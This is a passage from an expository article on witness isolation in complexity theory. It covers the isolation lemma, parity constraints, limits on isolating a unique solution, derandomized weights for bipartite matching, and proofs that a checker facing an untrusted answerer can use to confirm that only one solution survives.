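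The weights also have to be small. Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would give every matching a different total without randomness, but with 100 edges the largest weight would be 2^99, and no computer could write out the matrix entry 2^(2^99). With weights of at most 2m, the entries have at most 2m + 1 binary digits.

The method also handles extra conditions, such as requiring a perfect matching to have exactly k red edges. Chinmay and Sachdev multiply the entry for each red edge by a variable y. The square root of the determinant is then a polynomial in y, and the coefficient of y^k gives the weight of the lightest matching with k red edges, if that matching is unique. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms for Minimum Cut Problems* (2025) lists more recent uses of the lemma, such as in algorithms with very little memory, and adds one for algorithms that read their data as a stream. It describes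 removing the randomness from the lemma as a major open problem.

### Using fewer random bits

Drawing n weights from 1 to 2n takes about n log₂(2n) random bits, or 764 for 100 elements. In *Randomness-Optimal Unique Element Isolation with Applications to Perfect Matching and Related Problems* (1995), Chari, Rohatgi and Srinivasan showed that a number of bits proportional to log Z + log n is enough, where Z is any upper bound on the number of solutions. They also proved that no scheme can reduce this by more than a constant factor. The weights in their scheme are not independent, but they still single out one lightest set with high probability.

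The scheme needs far fewer random bits than independent weights when there are many elements and few solutions. *Space-Efficient Interior Point Method* (2020) gives a version that succeeds with probability at least 1/4. For a million elements and at most a thousand solutions, its final step uses about 410 random bits, while independent weights would need 21 million. But for choosing 20 items out of 40, the same step uses more than 800 bits, compared with about 250 for independent weights, and its weights can reach almost 100 billion. A checker with a problem of that size would do better with the original lemma.

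### "Lightest" is a claim about every solution

Random weights have two advantages over parity constraints for a checker facing an untrusted answerer. First, the draw never removes every valid answer, because a problem that has a solution always has a lightest one. Second, the guaranteed chance of a single answer is higher. For 20 items out of 40, the tight bound with d = 80 gives a chance of at least 77% that the lightest solution is unique, while the guarantee for parity constraints with an unknown number of solutions was 1 in 320.

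The checker can add up the submitted string's total but can't easily confirm that no other solution weighs less. The rule "submit the first solution in dictionary order" has the same problem, and is a special case of submitting the lightest solution. If the four items weigh 8, 4, 2 and 1, a string's total is the number it represents in binary, so the lightest solution is 0011, the first in dictionary order. Choosing the weights at random keeps them small and stops the answerer from knowing the lightest solution before the draw, but it doesn't make that solution easier to verify.

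Random weights also favour some solutions over others, while parity constraints treat them almost equally. Suppose the only valid answers are item 1 alone, and items 2 and 3 together. With weights from 1 to 8, item 1 is lighter in 84% of draws and the pair in 11%, with ties in the rest. A solution that contains another solution is never the lightest. An honest answerer cannot influence the result, but anyone who knows the valid answers can predict which is likely to be selected.

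### Guessing the weight

The checker can make the test easy again by choosing a number W and asking for a solution that weighs exactly W, since checking the weight takes one addition. If W is the lowest total and the lightest solution is unique, only that solution passes. But the checker doesn't know the lowest total, so it has to guess.

With d = 2n, no set weighs more than 2n². A random guess from 1 to 2n² is therefore right with probability 1/(2n²), and the weights are isolating with probability at least 1/2. The checker draws W separately from the weights, so it can multiply the two. The chance that exactly one solution survives is at least

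1/2 × 1/(2n²) = 1/(4n²).

If every solution has k elements, the guess only has to cover the numbers up to 2nk, and the bound improves to 1/(4nk).

Amnon Ta-Shma and Doron (2017), in *Toda's theorem*, use this conversion to prove a version of the Valiant–Vazirani theorem. Their problem is to find a clique of size k, meaning k vertices that are all joined to one another, in a graph with n vertices. They give each vertex a random weight w from 1 to 2n and replace it with a block of 2nk + w new vertices, all joined to one another. If two original vertices were joined, every vertex in one's block is joined to every vertex in the other's. A clique of k original vertices with total weight W becomes a clique of 2nk² + W new ones. The new problem is to find a clique of exactly 2nk² + r vertices, where r is a random guess from 1 to 2nk.

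Here r must match the heaviest clique, because any larger clique would contain many smaller ones of the size in question. For the same reason, the original graph must have no clique of more than k vertices. Graphs produced by the standard translation of SAT meet this condition. Chinmay and Sachdev call this proof simpler than the one with parity constraints.

In the six-solution example, every pair has two elements, so the checker draws weights from 1 to 8 and a guess W from 1 to 16. The chance that exactly one solution survives is guaranteed to be at least 1/32, but it is actually 20%, because W can also match a total that isn't the lowest. With weights 3, 7, 2 and 5, all six totals are different, and a guess of 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 or 12 leaves one solution. Over all draws, no solution survives 72% of the time, and two or more survive 8% of the time. Four parity constraints make both failures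 slightly less common.

Larger weights make ties rarer but W harder to guess. With the original lemma, d = 2n is the best compromise. The newer bounds also cover d < n, which makes a practical difference here. For n = 100, the original lemma guarantees a 1 in 40,000 chance of success with d = 200. It gives no guarantee with d = 63, where the tight bound gives about 1 in 15,500. Parity constraints guarantee a higher chance, 1 in 800.

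Most wrong guesses on a large problem are also worse than those in the small example. If a solution consists of 20 items chosen from 40, with weights up to 80, the lightest solution typically weighs around 420 and the heaviest around 1,200. A guess from 1 to 1,600 falls between those two weights about half the time. On average, well over 100 million solutions share each total in that range, and the answerer can submit any of them.

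## How likely can a single survivor be made?

For a 100-bit answer and an unknown number of solutions, random parity constraints guarantee only a 1 in 800 chance of leaving a single survivor, and random weights with a guessed total do worse. In 2012, Dell and colleagues proved that no method can do much better if it draws its constraint independently of the problem. Even a method that tailors its constraint to the problem probably can't succeed most of the time.

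### When the checker roughly knows the number of solutions

Black-box isolation picks a random constraint without looking at the problem. Examples include parity constraints and random weights with a guessed total. Any such constraint accepts a subset of the 2^n possible strings, and it succeeds if that subset contains exactly one solution.

To find the limit, Dell and colleagues fix the constraint and make the solutions random. Suppose the constraint accepts H strings, and each of the 2^n strings is a solution with probability q = N/2^n, independently of the others. There are then N solutions on average. Any of the H accepted strings can be the survivor, as long as the other H − 1 are not solutions, so exactly one survives with probability

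H × q × (1 − q)^(H−1).

Let x = Hq be the average number of survivors. If solutions are a small fraction of all strings, the best achievable value of this formula is practically the maximum of

x e^(−x).

The slope of this curve is (1 − x)e^(−x), which is zero at x = 1, so the maximum is 1/e, or about 37%. A random constraint is a random choice among fixed ones, so its average chance of leaving one survivor from these random solutions is also at most 1/e. There must then be some set of solutions for which its chance is no higher than that.

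The same approximation gives the chances of the other outcomes:

| Average number of survivors | No survivor | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| 1/2 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 91% |

Even at the best setting, 37% of draws give the checker nothing and 26% leave the answerer a choice.

A checker who knows N exactly can reach this ceiling in principle. *The Pursuit of Uniqueness* (Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, 2008) describes a filter that accepts each string independently with probability 1/N. Exactly one solution survives with probability (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is never below 1/e. If the checker knows N only to within a factor of two, a filter of this kind still leaves exactly one solution with probability at least e^(−2), or about 14%. Such filters are impractical to write down, like the completely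 random functions discussed earlier.

Parity constraints are practical, and they leave a single survivor with probability at least 1/8 when the checker knows N to within a factor of two (3/16 with the sharper calculation). If N is exactly 2^k and the checker knows it, k + 1 constraints leave half a survivor on average, and the earlier bound Np(1 − (N − 1)p) gives a probability above 1/4. A better black-box constraint could therefore improve on these guarantees by at most a factor of two.

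*BQP, meet NP* (2024) defines a stricter goal, almost-uniform isolation, in which every solution is about equally likely to be the only survivor. This matters to a checker who doesn't want the random draw to favour some answers. The filter with independent choices gives every solution the same chance of being the only survivor, and parity constraints give them equal chances to within a factor of two.

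### When the number of solutions is unknown

A constraint that suits one value of N fails at most others, just as 20 parity constraints were too few for 138 billion solutions and 60 were too many. Dell and colleagues turn this into a proof by making N equally likely to be 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n−1). For any fixed constraint, the average number of survivors doubles from each size to the next. Around the best size, the chances of exactly one survivor are roughly

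0.11, 0.19, 0.30, 0.37, 0.27, 0.07, 0.003.

Further to the left the chances halve at each step, and further to the right they shrink even faster. They add up to about 1.44 however many sizes there are, so the average over n sizes is at most about 1.44/n, which is 3.6% for a 40-bit answer and 1.4% for a 100-bit one. Fried and Yaron point out that this limit of order 1/n doesn't rest on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

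Parity constraints guarantee a chance of 1/(8n), about a twelfth of this ceiling, but they typically come closer to it. If the solutions are scattered at random, and N is neither very small nor close to 2^n, guessing the number of constraints succeeds with a chance of about 1.44/n. Random weights with a guessed total guarantee a chance of only order 1/n², and Chari and colleagues' scheme for saving random bits guarantees only order 1/n⁸ when used this way.

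The limit on black-box constraints does not apply to the rule "submit the lightest solution", because whether a string passes depends on which other strings are solutions. This dependence also makes the rule hard for the checker to test.

Knowing N more precisely also raises the chance of a single survivor. For many questions, the checker can estimate N from the structure of the problem, as with choosing 20 items out of 40. It could also ask the answerer about N, but then it would need protection against false replies.

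### When the constraint may depend on the problem

A checker who could solve the formula could isolate a solution with certainty by finding one and requiring the answer to be that exact string. Dell and colleagues asked whether a checker who can't solve the formula could still use the formula to design a better constraint.

They proved that an efficient method with a success chance noticeably above 2/3 exists if and only if NP has polynomial-size circuits, written NP ⊆ P/poly. This result is about non-uniform computation, in which a fast algorithm also gets a hint of polynomial length. The hint can depend only on the input's length and need not be computable. Most complexity theorists believe NP ⊆ P/poly is false, because it would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse.

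The proof uses the isolation method to compare formulas. Suppose first that the method always works. Suppose also that two formulas, A and B, have at most one solution each, and that we know A's solution, a. We apply the method to the formula "A or B".

- If B has no solution, a is the only solution of "A or B", so the method must keep it. If the method removes a, then B must have a solution.
- If B has a different solution, b, then "A or B" has two solutions and the method must remove one of them. Removing a shows that B is satisfiable, and removing b shows that A is.

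A formula A with a single solution a confirms another single-solution formula B if the method removes a or if a also solves B. In any pair of these formulas, at least one confirms the other, so among all those of length ℓ, some formula confirms at least half. We store that formula with its solution, set aside the ones it confirms, and repeat with the rest. This takes at most ℓ + 1 rounds because there are at most 2^ℓ formulas of length ℓ.

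The stored formulas and their solutions form the hint. To test a new formula, the algorithm pairs it with each stored one and applies the isolation method. The test succeeds with at least one stored formula if the new formula has exactly one solution, and with none if it has no solution. The Valiant–Vazirani reduction extends this test to formulas with any number of solutions.

If the method works only with probability p, the algorithm runs it many times. A now confirms B if a survives in less than a fraction p of the runs. Suppose both formulas have solutions and neither confirms the other. Then a and b each survive in at least a fraction p of the runs, so both survive together in at least 2p − 1 of them. But the method leaves two survivors in at most 1 − p of the runs. These bounds contradict each other if 2p − 1 > 1 − p, or p > 2/3.

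This style of proof can't work for probabilities below about 0.618. It uses only the facts that the method keeps a lone solution with probability at least p and that, given two solutions, it avoids keeping both with probability at least p. A filter that doesn't depend on the formula can also have these properties. If it accepts any given string with probability s, independently for any two strings, it keeps a lone solution with probability s and avoids keeping both of two with probability 1 − s². These probabilities are equal when s is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Since such filters already exist, the two facts alone can't imply anything surprising when p is below that value.

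Dell and colleagues also considered methods that never remove every solution. An efficient method of this kind would imply NP ⊆ P/poly even if its chance of isolating a solution were only 1/n or 1/n¹⁰. So a checker who wants a quick test that sometimes leaves a single survivor probably has to accept that some draws will leave none.

Their paper left open what happens for chances between 1/n and 2/3. In September 2026, Ben Daniel's *Constant-Probability Witness Isolation Implies NP ⊆ P/poly* settled most of this range by showing that any constant chance, however small, has the same consequence. The proof combines many formulas into one circuit. If one of them is unsatisfiable, the circuit's number of solutions depends on which one it is, and can be any power of two from 1 to 2^(d−1).

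As with black-box constraints, a choice that suits one number of solutions fails at most others. Any fixed set of accepted strings leaves exactly one solution with a chance of at most 2/d, averaged over the d sizes of solution set. A method that did better would have to distinguish the cases, and an algorithm could use that ability to recognise satisfiable formulas. To rule out a 10% chance, the proof needs 21 sizes, the largest with about a million solutions. For problems with only one or two solutions, the threshold is 3/5, just below the old barrier of 0.618. With more sizes, Ben Daniel also rules out a chance of 10/log L, where L is the length of the circuit's description.

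A second result covers a checker who studies the formula before choosing parity constraints. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Near-Inverse-Linear Barriers for Explicit Affine Witness Isolation*, shows that if the chance of leaving one survivor were of order 1/n^0.99, or 1/n to any other fixed power below one, then NP ⊆ P/poly would follow. So studying the formula hardly improves the guarantee for parity constraints. For other kinds of efficiently testable constraint, the range between 1/n and 1/log n is still open.

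All these results concern guarantees that must hold for every formula, so a checker could still do much better on a particular kind of question whose solutions it understands well.

### One constraint or a list of constraints

It is much easier to produce a list of constraints of which at least one isolates a solution. If each draw succeeds with probability p, at least one of t independent draws succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t. The guarantees so far then require these numbers of draws:

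| What the checker knows | Guaranteed chance per draw | Draws for 50% | Draws for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| N to within a factor of two | 3/16 | 4 | 23 |
| Only that n = 40 | 1/320 | 222 | 1,472 |
| Only that n = 100 | 1/800 | 555 | 3,682 |

An algorithm that only decides whether a formula has a solution can try every constraint on the list, but a checker facing an untrusted answerer needs a single constraint and doesn't know which one worked. Dell and colleagues note that the best known way to get a single constraint from such a list is to pick one at random, which brings the chance of success back down. A list on which most constraints worked would solve this, but their theorem implies that a list on which more than 2/3 work is as unlikely to exist as a way to generate a single constraint that works with probability above 2/3.

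The checker can instead use the constraints one at a time, redrawing whenever no answer comes back. What matters then is how many of the accepted answers were the only survivor, and the 1/e ceiling doesn't limit this. Let λ be the average number of survivors per draw. By pairwise independence, the average number of pairs of survivors is at most λ²/2. So two or more solutions survive with probability at most λ²/2, and at least one survives with probability at least λ − λ²/2. Among draws with any survivor, the share with more than one is therefore at most

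λ/(2 − λ).

With 43 parity constraints on a choice of 20 items out of 40, λ = 1/64. The checker then needs about 64 draws on average to get an answer, and the answerer has a choice in fewer than 1% of the draws that leave any solution. Each extra constraint roughly halves that share and doubles the number of draws. This calculation assumes that the answerer submits a survivor whenever there is one. If it can stay silent when it dislikes the survivor, every redraw gives it another chance at an answer it prefers.

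If N is small and the checker knows it exactly, the checker doesn't need a random constraint. Aharonov and colleagues point out that when a problem has exactly two solutions, there is only one way to list both in dictionary order. In the six-solution example, the checker can ask for all six strings in order, confirm that they are different and valid, and pick one itself. This is impractical with 138 billion solutions. It also fails if the checker undercounts, because an answerer asked for only five of the six strings can choose which one to leave out.

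### Short clauses and randomised checks

The helper variables that turn parity constraints into short clauses can increase the number of variables in a formula from n to about n², because there are about n constraints and each may add up to n helpers. This is a serious problem when the time to solve a formula is exponential in the number of variables. *The Complexity of Unique k-SAT* (Calabro, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2006) avoids it by using constraints that each involve only a limited number of variables.

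A sparse parity constraint rarely separates two solutions that differ in only a few bits. The method therefore uses these constraints first to reduce the solutions to a cluster of similar strings, then fixes a few randomly chosen bits at random values. The success probability is exponentially small, and the guarantee is better than that of fixing every bit at random only if each constraint may involve roughly 140 variables or more.

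This is of little use to a checker, but it is enough to compare exponential running times. Calabro and colleagues show that if formulas with clauses of at most three variables and at most one solution could be solved in time 2^(εn) for every ε > 0, so could formulas with any fixed clause length and any number of solutions. They also analyse an algorithm that, when clauses have at most three variables, takes about (2^n/N)^(2/3) steps on a formula with n variables and N solutions. For n = 100, that is about 2^40 steps with 2^40 solutions and about 2^67 with only one, so removing solutions can make an honest answerer's search much harder.

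Isolating one answer is also harder when the check itself is random, such as a test of a program on randomly chosen inputs. Aharonov and colleagues study checks that accept a good answer with probability at least 2/3 and a bad one with probability at most 1/3. Some answers may fall in between, and these borderline answers may exponentially outnumber the good ones. A filter strict enough to remove all the borderline answers would then almost certainly remove all the good ones too.

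Their solution is to divide the range between 1/3 and 2/3 into many narrow bands. If every band contained several times as many answers as all the bands above it, the total would soon exceed the number of possible strings. So at least one band must contain few enough answers that they don't greatly outnumber those above it. The reduction guesses which band this is, moves the pass mark there, and guesses roughly how many answers lie in the band and above it. If both guesses are right, there is a constant chance that exactly one of these answers survives and it lies above the band. The method also works when the checker has a quantum computer, if the answer is still an ordinary string. If the answer is a quantum state, the natural counterpart of a random filter accepts any two good states with almost equal probability, so it can't single one out.

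## Can the constraint be fixed in advance?

All the constraints so far depend on a random draw, and any draw can fail. A checker might prefer to publish one constraint that works for every question. Replacing random choices with fixed ones is called derandomization. Complexity theorists want to derandomize the isolation lemma because many algorithms use randomness only to choose isolating weights, and fixed weights would make those algorithms deterministic.

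### Weights that always isolate

Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on isolate one solution to every problem that has any. Each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so no two sets of elements have the same total. In the six-solution example, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give the six pairs totals of 12, 10, 9, 6, 5 and 3.

The drawback is that a problem with n elements needs weights up to n bits long. These weights don't make the answer easier to test, even though a checker can easily add 100-bit numbers. Each total belongs to only one string, so guessing the lowest total is as hard as guessing the answer itself. The weights are also far too large for the parallel matching algorithm.

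Much smaller weights can't work for every problem. If n elements have integer weights from 1 to d, the 2^n sets have at most nd + 1 different totals. When nd + 1 is less than 2^n, two sets must have the same total, and a problem whose only solutions are those two sets has a tie. To rule out such ties for 40 elements, the largest weight must be at least 27 billion.

### Publishing several sets of weights

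The checker could instead publish several weight functions, each of which assigns a weight to every element, so that at least one of them isolates a solution to any given problem. Agrawal, Gurjar and Thierauf (2020), in *Impossibility of Derandomizing the Isolation Lemma for all Families*, show that this doesn't help enough. If t functions with weights from 1 to d cover every possible collection of solutions, then

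t(nd + 1) ≥ 2^n.

So either t or d must be exponentially large. With 40 elements and weights up to 80, the checker would need at least 343 million functions.

Chari and colleagues had already proved a slightly stronger bound with a simple argument. Start with the collection of all 2^n sets. At least one of the t functions has a unique lightest set, so remove that set. The lowest total under that function rises by at least 1, and the lowest totals under the other functions don't fall. Repeat until only one set is left, which takes 2^n − 1 removals. The t lowest totals now add up to at least 2^n − 1. But none can exceed nd, so tnd must be at least 2^n − 1.

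This bound is nearly tight. Agrawal and colleagues give some elements the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, and use a separate function for each subset of the other elements. For 40 elements, this takes about a million functions with weights up to about a million.

The isolation lemma avoids this limit because it fixes the collection of solutions before drawing the weights. For any one collection, most choices of weights are good, but a published list has to be good for every collection.

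### Questions short enough to write down

There are 2^(2^n) collections of subsets of n variables, and almost none of them is the set of solutions to a formula short enough to write down. For formulas of limited length, there are short lists of weight functions in which at least one function isolates a solution to each formula. For example, at most 2^10,000 formulas with 100 variables fit into 10,000 bits. With random weights from 1 to 102,400, the chance of failing to isolate a solution to a given formula is at most 1/1,024, so the chance that 1,001 independent draws all fail is at most 1/2^10,010. The chance that a random list of 1,001 weight functions fails for even one of these formulas is therefore below 1 in 1,000. Almost any random list works, but there is no known practical way to confirm that a particular one does.

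Adam Klivans and Dieter van Melkebeek showed that, under a plausible assumption, an algorithm can construct a list of parity constraints in polynomial time. Their method uses a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that turns a short random seed into a long string that no test of limited size can distinguish from a random one. The seeds are short enough for the algorithm to try them all, using each output in place of the coin flips that would choose the constraints. The relevant test here is whether exactly one solution survives, which a circuit can check if it is given answers to SAT questions. Klivans and van Melkebeek therefore assume that some problem solvable in exponential time needs exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits are given those answers.

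Nobody has proved this assumption. Agrawal and colleagues cite a result in the other direction, in which Arvind and Mukhopadhyay showed that derandomizing the isolation lemma would itself prove that certain problems need large circuits. Even if the assumption were proved, a checker who needs a single constraint would still have to pick one from the list at random.

### Problems with few solutions

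*A Deterministic Separation Lemma* (2026) gives fixed weights of polynomial size that separate polynomially many sets, such as all groups of three vertices in a graph. Fenner, Gurjar and Thierauf (2016), in *Bipartite Perfect Matching is in quasi-NC*, use a standard method that takes the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and replaces each with its remainder after division by a small number. In the running example, dividing the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 by 2 leaves 0, 0, 0 and 1, so three pairs tie for the lightest. Dividing by 3 leaves 2, 1, 2 and 1, so items 2 and 4 are the only lightest pair.

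Two sets can tie after this step only if j divides the difference between their original totals. That difference is less than 2^n, so it can't be a multiple of every small number. Ten solutions made from 100 elements form 45 pairs, and some j no larger than 4,500 separates them all. But which j works depends on the solutions, which the checker usually doesn't know.

### Matching without random weights

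A graph can have exponentially many perfect matchings, far too many to separate in this way. Fenner and colleagues still found fixed weights of moderate size for bipartite graphs. In a bipartite graph, the vertices form two groups and every edge joins a vertex in one group to one in the other, as in a chart of which workers can do which jobs.

The edges on which two different perfect matchings differ form one or more cycles, whose edges alternate between the two matchings. The circulation of a cycle is the difference in weight between its edges from one matching and its edges from the other. The square from the earlier example is a cycle of length 4. Its circulation was 2 when its two matchings weighed 3 and 5, and 0 when they tied at 3.

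Two matchings can tie for the lightest only if every cycle on which they differ has circulation 0. Otherwise, we could replace the heavier half of a cycle with the lighter half and get a matching that weighs even less. Weights that gave every cycle a nonzero circulation would therefore isolate a matching. But there may be exponentially many cycles, and small weights can't do this for all of them at once, so the construction starts with the short ones:

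1. Choose weights that give every cycle of length 4, the shortest possible length, a nonzero circulation.
2. Keep only the edges that belong to at least one lightest perfect matching. Every cycle of length 4 loses at least one edge.
3. Choose new weights for the remaining cycles of length up to 8. Use these only to break ties between matchings that the earlier weights left equal, and again keep only the edges of the lightest matchings.
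4. Continue with lengths up to 16, 32 and so on until there are no cycles. The remaining edges form a single perfect matching.

Step 2 breaks the cycles because a cycle with nonzero circulation can't have all its edges in lightest matchings. Suppose one did. Let each edge in the graph have a share equal to the fraction of lightest matchings that use it, so that the shares at each vertex add up to 1. If we go around the cycle, alternately adding and subtracting the same tiny amount, the shares at each vertex still add up to 1. In a bipartite graph, this means that they still describe an average of perfect matchings. Since the circulation is nonzero, either this change or its reverse makes the average lighter than the lightest matching, which is impossible.

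The argument fails for other graphs. In a triangle, for example, if every edge has a share of 1/2, the shares at each vertex add up to 1, but a triangle has no perfect matching.

Doubling the length in each round keeps the number of cycles manageable. Suppose a graph with n vertices has no cycles of length r or less, and mark four evenly spaced vertices on a cycle of length up to 2r. Neighbouring marks are at most r/2 edges apart. If another such cycle had the same marks, the two cycles would take different routes between some pair of neighbouring marks, and those routes would contain a cycle of length at most r, which the graph does not have. So the four marks identify the cycle, and each round has at most n^4 cycles. The remainder method can handle that many with weights up to about n^6.

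A graph with 1,000 vertices takes nine rounds, and combining the nine sets of weights gives numbers of roughly 600 bits. If the graph has 500 vertices on each side and every possible edge, using powers of two as weights would require 250,000 bits, while random weights need 19. In general, the combined weights have on the order of log² n bits.

This construction also gives a list of weight functions instead of a single one. The right divisor j in each round depends on the graph, so the list has to include every combination of divisors. For 1,000 vertices, that is up to about 10^162 combinations. The length of the list is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than 2^n. A little randomness makes the list unnecessary. If we draw a prime divisor at random for each round from a larger range, the chance that all nine divisors work is at least 99%.

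*Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, June 2026) gave a deterministic parallel algorithm that finds a perfect matching in a bipartite graph with only polynomially many processors. This settled a question open for decades, but the algorithm doesn't fix its isolating weights in advance. It first tests whether a matching exists by replacing each edge's entry in a matrix with a block of fixed numbers and calculating the rank of the result. *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic NC* (Limaye and Husfeldt, 2026) works through an example with three vertices on each side, in which each block has 75 rows and 28 columns. *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC* (Kopparty and Saraf, 2026) later gave a simpler test with a smaller matrix.

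An extended version of the test gives the weight of the heaviest perfect matching. The algorithm can use this test to work out which edges remain after each round described above, then choose weights that suit those edges. The numbers stay small because the algorithm never has to combine the rounds into one large set of weights.

### Other structured problems

Svensson and Tarnawski extended the cycle-breaking method to graphs that aren't bipartite. *On the Complexity of the Odd-Red Bipartite Perfect Matching Polytope* (2026) lists further extensions, including one to totally unimodular polytopes. A polytope is a many-dimensional shape with flat sides, and here each corner represents a solution. Total unimodularity, a condition on the inequalities that define the shape, ensures that the corners have whole-number coordinates. There was still no such construction for perfect matchings with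 an exact number of red edges, even in bipartite graphs.

Some graphs allow much smaller weights. *Path Isolation and Reachability in Surface-Embedded Graphs* (2026) gives fixed weights of order log n bits for certain bipartite graphs drawn on surfaces such as a doughnut. These graphs must have only polynomially many cycles along which we could cut the surface without dividing it in two.

*Derandomizing Isolation in Space-Bounded Settings* (van Melkebeek and Prakriya, 2019) reduces the number of random bits needed to isolate a route through a directed graph to the order of (log n)^1.5. However, its weights are also that many bits long, while the isolation lemma's weights have only on the order of log n bits. The paper also shows that a method with very little memory probably can't reduce a graph to just one of its original routes with a chance noticeably above 2/3. The proof adapts Dell and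 colleagues' argument about SAT.

### Weights from borrowed memory

Several results since 2025 take the weights from a memory that is already full of unrelated data. A catalytic logspace machine has very little memory of its own, but it can use a large, full memory as long as it restores the contents at the end. *Bipartite Matching is in Catalytic Logspace* (Agarwala and Mertz, 2025) showed that such a machine can find the largest possible matching in a bipartite graph. *Linear Matroid Intersection is in Catalytic Logspace* (Agarwala, Alekseev and Vinciguerra, 2025) extended the method to a more general problem.

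The machine reads part of the borrowed data as weights. If the weights isolate a solution, it can find that solution easily. If they don't, the tie makes one of the weights redundant. In the running example, weights 3, 7, 2 and 3 produce a tie because item 4 weighs exactly its threshold. That threshold depends only on the other three weights, so the machine can erase the last 3 and recalculate it later. After enough ties, it has freed enough space to run an ordinary algorithm, and it restores the erased weights at the end.

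Arvind, Chakraborty and Datta (2026), in *Derandomizing Isolation In Catalytic Logspace*, extend this to every search problem in NP. However, their machine needs an oracle to determine whether some solution weighs at most a given amount. If an untrusted answerer acted as the oracle, the checker would have no quick way to confirm a "no".

### Aiming at a fixed constraint

A fixed constraint is risky if the answerer, or someone who shares its aims, can influence the question. Suppose the checker always gives the four reviewers in the earlier example weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so that the lightest solution is 0011. That solution is unique, but anyone who controls the order of the list can get two particular reviewers chosen by putting them last.

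Fixed parity constraints have the same weakness. If the checker has announced that the first and third bits must be equal and the second must be 1, 0101 is the only valid answer left, so someone who knows the constraints in advance can put the favoured reviewers second and fourth.

Someone who can shape the question more freely can also create a tie. With fixed weights of 3, 7, 2 and 5, item 4 alone weighs as much as items 1 and 3 together. If these are the only two solutions, the answerer can submit either.

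Drawing the constraint after the question is settled avoids this weakness. With random weights, the chance of a tie is then at most n/d, however carefully someone wrote the question. The question's author can still make a solution with few elements more likely to be selected, but less so with parity constraints.

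## How can the checker know that no second answer survived?

No matter how the checker chooses its constraint, it sees only the string the answerer submits. It can quickly confirm that this string is a survivor, but it can't tell from the string whether there were others. Anyone who knows a second survivor can prove it exists by showing it, but an answerer that wants to stay free to choose between survivors has no reason to do so. The claim that there is no other survivor is a coNP claim and may have no short proof.

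### Deciding uniqueness is hard

The question of whether a formula has exactly one solution combines an NP claim, that there is at least one, with a coNP claim, that there are not two or more. Complexity theorists call the class of such questions D^P. *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions* also proves that this question is D^P-hard under randomized reductions, so it is at least as hard as any other question in D^P, if random choices are allowed when translating that question into this one.

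Checking the submitted string settles the NP half of the question, whether a valid answer exists. The other half, whether a second answer exists, is harder to settle because ruling one out is as hard as showing that a formula has no solution. Given any formula F, we can add a new variable y and ask for an assignment in which either y is true and F holds, or y and all the other variables are false. The all-false assignment is a solution, and a second exists exactly when F has a solution. A checker that could always rule out a second solution quickly could therefore recognise every unsatisfiable formula quickly.

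The checker can't avoid the problem by merging many draws into one question. Chang and Rohatgi, in *On Unique Satisfiability and Randomized Reductions*, discuss why repetition doesn't improve the Valiant–Vazirani reduction as it improves many randomized methods. Improving it that way would require an efficient method for combining a list of formulas into one that has exactly one solution whenever at least one formula on the list has exactly one. No such method exists unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

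### Adding more constraints than necessary

The simplest assurance is statistical. If λ = Np solutions survive a draw on average, then by the bound derived earlier, at most a fraction λ/(2 − λ) of the draws with any survivor have more than one. The checker needs about 1/λ draws to get an answer.

| Average survivors per draw, λ | Second survivor, given at least one | Draws needed on average |
|---|---|---|
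| 0.1 | at most 5% | about 10 |
| 0.01 | at most 0.5% | about 100 |
| 0.001 | at most 0.05% | about 1,000 |

Making a second survivor ten times rarer takes ten times as many draws, and an honest answerer has to search through all of them.

The occasional second survivor is also worth little to the answerer. Suppose it prefers half of the N solutions. One of these survives a given draw with chance at most λ/2, and some solution survives with chance at least λ(1 − λ/2). If the answerer submits something whenever it can, its favourites make up at most

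(1/2)/(1 − λ/2)

of the accepted answers. That is 52.6% for λ = 0.1 and 50.3% for λ = 0.01, compared with the 50% that chance alone would give. An answerer that falsely reports that nothing survived can do much better than this.

The checker also has to know N to set λ. If there are ten times as many solutions as the checker assumes, a planned λ of 0.1 is actually 1. If the solutions are also scattered at random, about 42% of the draws that leave any solutions leave more than one. The checker could estimate λ from how often it gets an answer, but an answerer that hides some survivors makes the estimate too low, and a checker that trusted it would add too few constraints.

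The answerer could instead prove the value of N before the draw. In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) turn certificates from a counting program into Lean theorems that a formula has exactly N solutions. They did this for 96 of the 180 formulas in a 2022 counting competition. They also proved that there are about 1.09 × 10^20 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 × 8 grids in which each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. The certificates for that count take up 7.9 terabytes.

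### Proving that nothing else remains

To be certain that a particular draw left only one answer, the checker can add a blocking clause, which rules out only the submitted string, and ask the answerer to prove that the resulting formula has no solution. This is a standard way to finish an exhaustive search. *Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025), for example, describes blocking each solution found and then producing a certificate that none is left.

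In the six-solution example, the constraints x1 + x3 = 0 and x2 = 1 left only 0101. The blocking clause for that string is "x1 or not x2 or x3 or not x4". A proof that nothing else survived takes two steps:

1. x1 is false. If it were true, x3 would also be true, because the first constraint makes them equal, and x2 is true by the second constraint. But the formula requires at least one of items 1, 2 and 3 to be left out.
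2. No assignment is possible. Since x1 is false, so is x3. Since x2 is true, the blocking clause makes x4 false. But the formula requires at least one of items 1, 3 and 4 to be chosen.

SAT solvers can write such arguments in a format called LRAT. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, explains that each step adds a clause and lists the earlier clauses that justify it. The checking program assumes that the new clause is false and goes through the list in order. Each listed clause must force the value of another variable, except the last, which must be violated. Here the first step adds "not x1", and the second adds the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. The program never has to search, so it can be small. An older format, DRAT, leaves out the lists, so the program has to find the relevant clauses itself.

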